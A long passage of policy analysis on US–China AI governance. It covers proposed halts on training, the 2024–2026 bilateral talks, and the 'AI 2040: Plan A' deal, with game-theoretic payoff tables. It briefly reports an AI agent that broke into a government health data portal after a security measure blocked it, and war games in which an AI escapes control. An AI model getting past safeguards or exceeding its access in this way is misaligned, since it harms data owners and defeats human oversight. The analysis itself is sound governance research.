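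This comparison counts against enforcement only if states can find such flaws. Usually there might be no flaw to exploit, and a defector would then have to tamper with chips one by one. But a state could search for flaws in secret and defect only if it found one, so enforced rules might seem stable until they suddenly failed. Enforcement would be the better choice if a few hours of forbidden computing could bring victory, because a report of the violation would come too late. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a quick victory particularly plausible in 2025.

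### A halt instead of a joint project

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would stop dangerous AI development instead of sharing it. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than some leading models had used by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level.

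The authors expect inspectors to need physical access to the chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant checks like those Aarne and Petrie describe. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The authors estimated in 2025 that if the United States had paused alone, a Chinese company would have caught up in about six months. If both countries had paused, they would have had perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

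Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project. The threat of disruption resembles MAIM and has the same credibility problem, especially if the violator is one of the two leading members. Members could keep their existing chips, so a violator might not need long to build a dangerous system. The proposal allows this risk in order to preserve safe uses of AI. If countries dismantled their chips and factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

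A halt is easier to agree on than a joint project in that it avoids many of the hardest questions, including who would own the system, what goals it would have and where the weights would be. It also creates no finished superintelligence for one party to seize. A joint project would need almost all the verification that a halt needs, because its members would have to know that nobody was building a rival system outside it.

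However, a state that expects to win gains less from a halt. Suppose a halt is worth 40 to each side. In the earlier race, with a 20% chance of destroying the prize, A expected 38 and B expected 22, so both would prefer the halt. If that chance is only 10%, A expects 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44 from racing and refuses. B expects 26, so it could pay A between 4 and 14 to accept. A safe joint project would produce the whole prize of 100, which could give A 55 and B 45 without a separate payment.

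Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody yet knows how to make a joint project safe. They think an international body would know no more than a company about how to align a superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats the choice between pausing and racing as a matter of each state's self-interest, so a halt depends on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence is.

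A halt must also last, possibly for decades. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the monitored level. So, in addition to large training runs, the draft bans research that would lead towards superintelligence. Inspectors would have to track thousands or tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. If some research escaped the ban, a violator could build a dangerous system more quickly each year, and the temptation to defect would grow.

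One condition the authors suggest for lifting the halt is a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The parties might therefore face the questions about a joint project later, when they know more about safety but the balance of power may have changed. In mid-2025, the authors thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt, and they proposed that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures.

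## The US–China talks on AI, 2024–2026

Since 2024 the United States and China have mostly discussed confidence-building measures of this kind. By the end of November 2026 they had agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, that officials should meet to discuss AI, and that each side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents. American officials also reported an understanding about other major military operations. The two governments had not agreed to limit training, admit inspectors or build anything together. The talks show how much trouble they have had with steps far smaller than joint control. Neither is known to have offered the other joint control, so there is no known case of either refusing it.

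### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

The Americans sent specialists in technology policy to the talks, who wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a diplomat responsible for relations with North America, complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither side could give the other what it wanted, because the American specialists had no power to lift export controls and the Chinese diplomat could promise little about how Chinese laboratories test their models.

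In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. The promise about nuclear weapons was easy to make because neither government wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, so each would probably have followed the rule even if the other hadn't agreed to it. It is also very hard to check, since a missile launch looks the same from outside whether a person or a computer ordered it.

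President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to 水母网's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese television report.

### The Washington agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026 to prepare for Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called their discussion of AI the first under the two countries' trade consultations. Talks on AI had moved from foreign-policy officials to economic ones. This may help, because economic officials can offer tariff cuts or farm purchases in return for a concession on AI.

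At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
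| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that the two governments could leave a summit with different accounts of what they had agreed.

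A more serious gap is that the American fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. It was also uncertain whether the channel existed yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood it was already running, but Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from late September, described it as still a concept. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff it or what would happen after a warning.

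The channel might be useful in incidents like a near miss from earlier in the year. CNN reported in September that an American military intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and that the resulting report wrongly described the ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. According to Huxiu's account of the story, aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled before a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment. With a working channel, American officials could have asked Beijing about the ship, though they might not have believed the answer.

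Huxiu's commentator suspects that the CNN story led to the agreement, because Bessent and He met two days after it appeared. But Rudd says the two sides had already agreed in principle in May, so the story can at most have sped up the final agreement.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had raised expectations in a speech nine days earlier. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said a dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing methods for testing AI and creating a direct channel for alerts.

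Afterwards Bessent described something different. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The report mentions no progress on testing or alerts. The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, uses the phrase "minimum guardrails", which could describe either account.

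It is unclear whether officials also held the exchange that both governments had promised for November. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. If the leaders' conversation was that exchange, its main known result is the understanding about military decisions.

That understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has the same weakness. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how it would work. It also would not have helped in the cargo ship incident, because human officers sent the aircraft and a human analyst had passed on the chatbot's mistake. A useful rule would have to specify how much checking a person must do before acting on a machine's advice, and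 neither government could easily see whether the other's officers had done it.

### What a lead is worth

Bessent has said that talks with China were possible because the United States was "in the lead". After Shenzhen he added that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the bargaining model, the side that is ahead gets better terms and still gains from a deal. But Bessent treats the lead as a condition for talking, and anyone who thinks that way will reject an agreement that shrinks it. China has little reason to sign an agreement that makes its lag permanent.

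The two sides may not agree on how large the American lead is. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Huxiu's commentator thinks the gap in models has almost closed, and cites a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, which means users would prefer the American answer about 55% of the time. Both claims could be true, because a country can build good models with inferior chips. The ranking also covers only models that companies have submitted for comparison, so it leaves out any that either country has kept private.

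Such differences can eliminate a bargaining range, as in the earlier example of two over-optimistic sides. If the United States thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the race and China thinks it has a 50% chance, they expect 70 − 10 = 60 and 50 − 10 = 40 from racing. These add up to the whole prize of 100, leaving nothing to bargain over. If both also believe that the race has a 20% chance of destroying the prize, they expect 0.8 × 70 − 10 = 46 and 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30, which leaves 24 to bargain over. Two governments that disagree about who is winning could therefore still find a deal if both take the danger seriously.

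### Chips for safety

China has wanted relief from export controls since the Geneva talks, and in return it could offer safer practices in its laboratories, which would protect Americans too. American analysts have rejected this exchange, and the US government has kept it out of the talks. Huxiu reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls were not on September's agenda. The Commerce Department tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

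Their case is strong, but it depends on how much the chips would help China. If the United States is the side with a 60% chance of winning in the earlier race, which had a 20% chance of disaster, its expected value is 38 and China's is 22. Suppose China offers safety practices that would cut the chance of disaster to 10%, and asks for chips in return.

| American chance of winning after the exchange | The United States expects | China expects |
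|---|---|---|
| No exchange: 60% | 38 | 22 |
| 55% | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| 50% | 35 | 35 |

Both sides gain if the chips reduce the American chance to 55%, but the United States loses if they reduce it to 50%. The most it could give up is just under seven percentage points.

The exchange also has a commitment problem, because chips keep working after delivery and a laboratory can abandon its safety practices at any time. If China had a 45% chance of winning after the exchange, it would gain by abandoning those practices whenever doing so raised its chance above about 51%, even though the danger would return to 20%. The United States' expected payoff would then be about 29, much less than if it had never sold the chips.

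Renting chips to China would be safer than selling them, because the owners of data centres outside China could cut off access if Chinese laboratories broke their promises. But American policy has moved in the opposite direction. The restrictions announced before Shenzhen also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. One reason to restrict renting is that a tenant could train a powerful model and copy its weights before anyone noticed a violation.

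American chips may also be losing their value as a bargaining tool. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few of them because it is trying to develop its own chips. If he is right, China would probably want chips better than the H200 in exchange for safety commitments, and the United States is least willing to sell those.

The two governments could trade something else. Their consultations already cover tariffs and farm exports. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said that progress on agriculture would be easier and could build trust. The United States could reverse a tariff cut if China broke its word, but the cut would probably not be enough to secure a restriction on technology that either government thinks vital to its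 security.

### The price of a warning

The incident channel avoids most of these difficulties because neither side has to give up any capability. Stan reports that the United States first proposed it for incidents that threaten national security. But a warning still reveals information to the other side. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing reported it, American officials would learn what the model could do and how the laboratory had failed to contain it.

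Suppose each country has one serious incident a year. A warning gives the country that receives it a benefit of 20 units, while the sender loses 5 through embarrassment and exposed secrets. If both report, each gains 15 a year. A country that hides its incident avoids the loss of 5, but if the other finds out and closes the channel for the following year, it loses that year's gain of 15. Hiding an incident is therefore the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above one third.

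A vague threshold makes incidents easier to hide, since a government can claim they were not serious enough to report. According to Huxiu, the Washington summit left open who decides what counts as a serious threat, and China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wanted the two countries to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what would happen if one of them failed to do so.

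Governments also need to hear about incidents from their own companies, because a channel between Washington and Beijing would be of little use if companies took months to report them. According to the Chinese television report, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026 after a security measure had blocked it. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September.

### Reasons for distrust

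On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Huxiu points out that China replied to the accusation but still attended the talks. This suggests China expected some benefit from them, though it may have been the tariff cuts.

Distillation matters for bargaining because it could let China catch up without buying chips or reaching an agreement. It also makes American officials wary of technical cooperation. The testing methods that Bessent wanted to share could help China make its models safer, but detailed test results would show how capable American models were.

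In October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The United States justifies its chip controls in much the same way, so each government can describe its own restrictions as precautions and the other's as hostile.

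A month later the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI without China. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive" circles. China would presumably object to MacAskill's project for the same reason, since its nine founders would also exclude China.

### What the talks should cover

Analysts at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, favour a narrow technical exchange. Engineers could compare tests and safeguards without settling the larger rivalry, and each country could use what it learned even if the other broke off the talks. If both governments sent technical people, they would avoid the mismatch between the delegations in Geneva. But the exchange would probably not slow a race, since no one would be obliged to stop when a model failed a test.

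The Center for American Progress, another think tank, would focus on loss of control, the risk on which the two governments' interests are closest. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told Chinese television that no country wants AI to take over, just as neither Cold War power wanted a global nuclear war. Bessent seems to agree, at least partly. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that runaway agents were among the main risks on which he hoped to reach a common view with China. But a shared fear helps only if each government thinks its rival's system is more likely to get out of control than to win.

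Chinese proposals tend to be broader. Yuyuan Tantian called for the two countries to classify risks together before writing more complicated rules, and to involve more countries. It also quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thought his state could start building trust while the federal government moved slowly. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next consider what developers must do before releasing a system. Of these ideas, common duties before release would come closest to joint control, even if each government enforced them at home.

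Researchers who want a treaty, such as the verified halt to large training runs described earlier, can fairly object that nothing discussed so far would stop either country from building a dangerous system. Supporters of smaller steps can reply that governments that cannot define an incident are not ready to inspect each other's data centres. The two approaches are compatible if technical talks produce tests and definitions that a treaty could use, but they conflict if governments treat the talks as a substitute for limits.

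### Whether either government sees a gain

The American government does not seem to want joint control, which is the clearest evidence that the lack of a deal is not a bargaining failure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen. In the model's terms, the administration counts a common regulator as a loss in itself. It may also think the danger is too small, or the American lead too large, for the benefits to make up for that loss.

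China's position is harder to interpret. It has called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. When a reporter asked whether the new dialogue, with its narrow focus on safety and alerts, meant that China was moving toward the American approach, its foreign ministry spokesman restated the preference for the UN (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). China may sincerely want common rules, but a country that is behind can gain from calling for rules whether or not it would obey them, particularly when it expects its rival to refuse. Only a specific offer to limit its own training, with inspections, would distinguish the two motives, and China is not known to have made one.

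The evidence for a bargaining failure is stronger on the smaller questions. Both governments say they want warnings about serious incidents, yet after two months they had not published a definition of an incident. Both would benefit from safer Chinese laboratories, but neither can rely on the other to keep a deal trading safety measures for chips. Bargaining theory predicts these problems of private information and commitment. The delay also has a more ordinary explanation, since two months is a short time in diplomacy and trade took up much of the agenda.

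The two governments could improve the incident channel without resolving their larger rivalry. They could begin with events that directly threaten the other country, such as an AI agent breaking into its computers, because the victim might discover these anyway and hiding them would be risky. They could then agree on a reporting deadline and a short standard report that leaves out technical secrets. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. An agreed list of reportable incidents would be a modest result, but each side would have some chance of checking the other's compliance, unlike with the promises about military decisions.

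## AI 2040: Plan A, a deal backed by mutual vulnerability

In July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, a research group called the AI Futures Project proposed a far more ambitious agreement between their countries. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. The sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes, year by year, how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

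### Separate systems under matching limits

Plan A would not create a jointly owned AI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling their own models, and each government would regulate its own country's companies. Each country would therefore still have its own AI if the deal collapsed, and, as with a halt, the governments would not have to agree on a single system's goals. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as fundamentally an arms control deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, complains in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that critics keep accusing him of proposing a global regulator.

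In the story, the American president proposes the deal in 2029. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Auditors from both countries check that the factories ship only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, the group behind it expects these methods to find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to audited data centres, or "whitesites", where each side can see what the other is doing.

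All training of new models stops for about six months. Engineers refit existing data centres so that they can serve customers but cannot carry out large training runs, and build new ones for training. Much of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet. Kokotajlo says the governments could begin without it by switching the chips off and sending people to check that they are cold, but nobody could use those chips in the meantime. He expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

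Training resumes under "total research transparency". The training data centres publish logs of their activity, including the design of each model and the methods the company used to train and align it. Conversely, conversations with customers stay private, and the companies keep their model weights secret.

Publishing training methods is an unusual answer to the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors cannot steal a method that its owner has already published. But the United States has more methods worth publishing than China does, so it would give up more. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese intelligence is probably getting the American methods anyway. He also disagrees with some of his co-authors, who thought ordinary audits would be enough, because a company could race between monthly visits or pass off dangerous training as harmless research.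 Rival companies and governments could read published logs continuously.

Both countries then continue developing AI under a ceiling on capability, which they raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment. They build superintelligence around 2040, or later if alignment is still unsolved. Other countries join the deal along the way. The group expects the economy to double about once a year, so the pace is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race.

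The missing 1.5% of chips could supply a secret project, but the group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Its share of the world's computing would also fall from 1.5% to about 0.015% if the hidden stock stayed the same and legal computing grew a hundredfold by 2033, as it does in the scenario.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

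The growth in legal computing creates a different problem. A country that is a year away from superintelligence when it signs in 2029 would have many more chips if the deal collapsed in 2033, and Kokotajlo thinks it might then be only a month away. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing, leaving both with as much computing power as they had before. The owners would agree in advance to leave these data centres exposed, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction states would have to sabotage data centres that their owners were trying to protect.

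One method is a switch like the one suggested for MacAskill's project, which would stop chips from working unless they kept receiving a code, in this case from the rival country. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which thousands of small circuits spread through each chip block its essential functions unless they have recently received authorisation.

The other method is to build each country's new data centres near its rival. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's data centres, though Kokotajlo expects that staff would wreck the chips before troops arrived. He would use both methods, because some politicians distrust technical locks and others would never agree to build abroad. He is not committed to Canada or Mongolia, and thinks other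 countries would volunteer to host the data centres in return for money and influence.

A small example shows how the threat discourages defection. Suppose A and B each get 50 from keeping the deal. If A secretly starts racing with all its new computing power, it has a 90% chance of winning a prize of 100. If B responds by destroying A's new data centres, A destroys B's, and the two race at even odds with their old chips. Racing reduces each side's payoff by 10, and losing its new data centres reduces it by another 20.

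| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 50 | 50 |
| A races, and B races without destroying anything | 90 − 10 = 80 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| A races, and both lose their new data centres | 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 | 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 |

A gains 30 by defecting if B leaves the data centres alone and loses 30 if B destroys them. A should therefore keep the deal if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to destroy them. B would do so in this example, because it gets 20 by destroying them and 0 by leaving them alone.

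But the loss would grow as the economy came to depend on AI. If each side lost 45 instead of 20 when the data centres were destroyed, both would end up with −5, and B would do better to leave A's data centres alone. Economic growth would therefore make the threat less believable, even though the punishment would hurt more. Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would start large and keep rising, and wants them to be large enough that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff.

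Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because the victim would retaliate. Under Plan A, the victim of a violation has to attack first, and fear of retaliation may stop it. The threat meant to deter the violator could therefore protect it.

The threat would also be less believable from China than from the United States. According to Forethought, the scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's computing in 2040 and China 20%. Each country keeps a reserve that its rival cannot destroy, and the United States holds 80% of these reserves and China 8%. With only the reserves left, China would fall from more than half the American level to a tenth of it. If this left China with a 20% chance of winning, it would get 20 − 10 − 20 = −10 by responding to an American violation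 and 0 by doing nothing.

Fear of a catastrophe could make B's threat to destroy the data centres credible again. Suppose B values a catastrophe at −100 and thinks A's sudden race has a 50% chance of causing one, compared with 20% for a slower race on the old chips. Even if losing the data centres lowers B's payoff by 45 and the odds afterwards are even, B expects −35 from destroying them and −55 from holding back. The deal would therefore be most stable while both governments feared superintelligence, and a new leader who was less worried could weaken it without breaking any rule.

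### After a false alarm

Suppose a monitoring device fails and B cannot tell whether A is racing. With the payoffs in the table, B gets 20 by destroying the data centres, whether or not A is racing. Waiting gets B 50 if A is not racing and 0 if it is. B should wait unless it thinks A is more than 60% likely to be racing.

The alarm could also tempt an innocent A to cheat. Suppose B would respond to a real violation 70% of the time. A then expects 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 from racing, which is less than the 50 it gets from keeping the deal. But if A thinks B is more than 40% likely to destroy its data centres by mistake, keeping the deal is worth less than 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38, and A would do better to race while it still has the chips. The threat therefore deters A only if B can usually tell whether A has cheated.

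The newsletter writer Dave Friedman warns of this "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. A nuclear power can wait out a false alarm because some of its weapons would survive an attack, but Plan A's data centres are meant to be easy to destroy. Kokotajlo, who calls the arrangement an off-ramp from a world war, could reply that a mistake would cost money but kill no one, and that public logs would clear up many misunderstandings before anyone acted.

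The evidence might still be hard to interpret, as critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also warn. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. It adds that a state might destroy data centres for other reasons. If the Chinese economy depended less on AI than the American one, China could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's data centres. American officials who foresaw this would object to giving China the power to do so.

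### The authors' own odds

The group does not expect governments to adopt the plan. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Friedman reports 3–15% for the individual authors and says that, in their analysis, the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo soon revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan, which may explain why the ranges differ.

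If Plan A has a 3% to 20% chance of being adopted and a 52% chance of surviving ten years in good condition, the chance of both is about 2% to 10%. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to Russian roulette but recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

A 48% chance of failure over ten years works out to about 6% a year if the risk is constant. That is not unusually pessimistic. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while Russia and the United States had strategic arms treaties for decades before the last one expired in 2026. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more neglected danger than a secret project.

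The group has also run about 100 war games. In most, the players start shortly before AI automates AI research, and they usually race. Sometimes they agree to shut everything down, but typically after an AI has escaped. About ten games began with both countries wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one of these, the players limited computing without making research transparent and made little progress on alignment, and a new American administration then abandoned the limits. The games are useful for finding ways the plan could fail, but they provide little evidence about whether governments would sign, because the better games started with both sides willing.

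### Dry tinder

A breakdown would be worse the later it happened, because the computing power built up in the meantime would speed up an intelligence explosion. Forethought calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On these figures, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

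Companies would also publish new algorithms that the governments considered too dangerous to use, and a defector could start using all of them at once.

The plan therefore depends on destroying the data centres in time. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the defector might already have a superintelligence, or might have copied its weights and methods to a safer place. Destroying the data centres would not be enough, because robots and chip factories could quickly replace them. The scenario places the robots and factories within the rival's reach too, so carrying out the threat would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, since Nvidia alone lobbied the American government into lifting export controls on its chips.

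Forethought suggests fixing this by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

Kokotajlo concedes that a country might call the others' bluff. He imagines that after some real progress on alignment, under a new American president who strongly favours AI, some American companies say they can reach superintelligence safely and start letting AI improve itself. He argues that other governments would destroy the data centres if they were terrified, and would hold back only if they thought things would probably be fine. Either way, he says, the world would have had several more years to study the danger than in a race. He is convincing about the extra years, but a government might also hold back because the economic loss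 from destroying the data centres is certain and immediate, while the catastrophe is only possible. B holds back for this reason in the example, when the data centres become too valuable.

The dry tinder matters less if a race would be very dangerous even without the plan. Forethought notes that if a race is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion and kept the risk at 10%, the plan could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

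Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories instead, while letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, the parties would need years to build the missing computers. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable plan, but he prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He adds that extra computing could make safer methods practical, such as an AI whose reasoning people can read, which might need ten times as much computing as one whose reasoning they cannot, and that better algorithms, unlike data centres, would leak to secret projects. Forethought replies that governments could start with slow software progress and allow more data centres later if needed, while destroying existing data centres would be much harder politically.

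### Who would gain from the deal

Friedman's main objection is that verification cannot create a bargaining range if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a version that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

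In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, the group argues that China would accept because it is losing the race and will eventually realise this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses more doubt, putting the American lead in models at about eight months and listing many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants and robots. Kokotajlo answers that if China caught up, it would want the deal less but the United States would want it more.

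He thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead. Under the deal it would keep more computing power than China throughout, and he is open to terms that are less generous to China. He also argues that nearly all Americans have their own reasons to support a deal. A president or a chief executive might hope to control a superintelligence, but without a deal ordinary citizens, soldiers and most employees of AI companies would risk living under a dictator. This is a good argument about what Americans would gain, but the people with the most to lose from a deal are also best placed to block it.

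The earlier race example can test Friedman's objection. With a 20% chance of disaster, the United States expected 38 from racing and China expected 22. Suppose a lasting deal is worth 85 in total, after allowing for a 15% chance of catastrophe, and the deal has a 48% chance of collapsing. If it collapses, China will have caught up by then, so the two sides will race at even odds. The table shows how much each side would need from a lasting deal to make signing worthwhile.

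| | 20% chance of disaster in the later race | 50% chance of disaster in the later race |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's payoff if the deal collapses | 30 | 15 |
| Least the United States needs if it lasts | 45 | 59 |
| Least China needs if it lasts | 15 | 28 |
| Total needed, out of 85 | 60 | 88 |

In the first case there is a bargaining range, but the United States needs more than half of the benefits to agree. One reason is that if the deal collapsed, the United States would get 30 instead of the 38 it could have had by racing immediately, while China would get 30 instead of 22. China might therefore sign the deal, catch up and then leave. In the second case, the dry tinder has made a collapse so dangerous that no division of the benefits satisfies both sides.

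Friedman's objection is therefore too strong if he means that verification does not widen the bargaining range. Better verification could make the deal last longer, which would reduce what each side needs from it. But he also suggests that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. The bargaining range of 25 in the first case would disappear if the two governments together counted inspection and published research as a loss of more than 25.

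### Deciding what is too dangerous

Even if both countries signed and could see everything the other did, they would still have to agree on what to forbid. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to make AI learn on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators point out that a model that changes after release can no longer be tested beforehand. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

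*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is hardly a deal, because it contains no procedure for settling disputes, and asks whether the plan is to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has a system meant to produce different results from those that raw power would. A government asked to expose much of its economy to its main rival would want to know what steps would come before anyone starts destroying things.

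Kokotajlo replies in the comments that the group debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. According to the essay, the plan probably lacks a procedure for settling disputes because any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

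It might still help if either country could suspend a disputed method for, say, 90 days while experts from both countries examined it. The country that was behind would be tempted to use suspensions to slow the leader down, so each side might get only a few a year. This would not settle a serious disagreement, but it would give both governments an alternative to threatening each other's data centres.

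Adding members would complicate the threat behind the deal as well as the voting. Forethought asks where Europe would put its data centres if it caught up. If some were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own, and the United States would have to rely on China to help enforce the agreement.

### What inspectors could not establish

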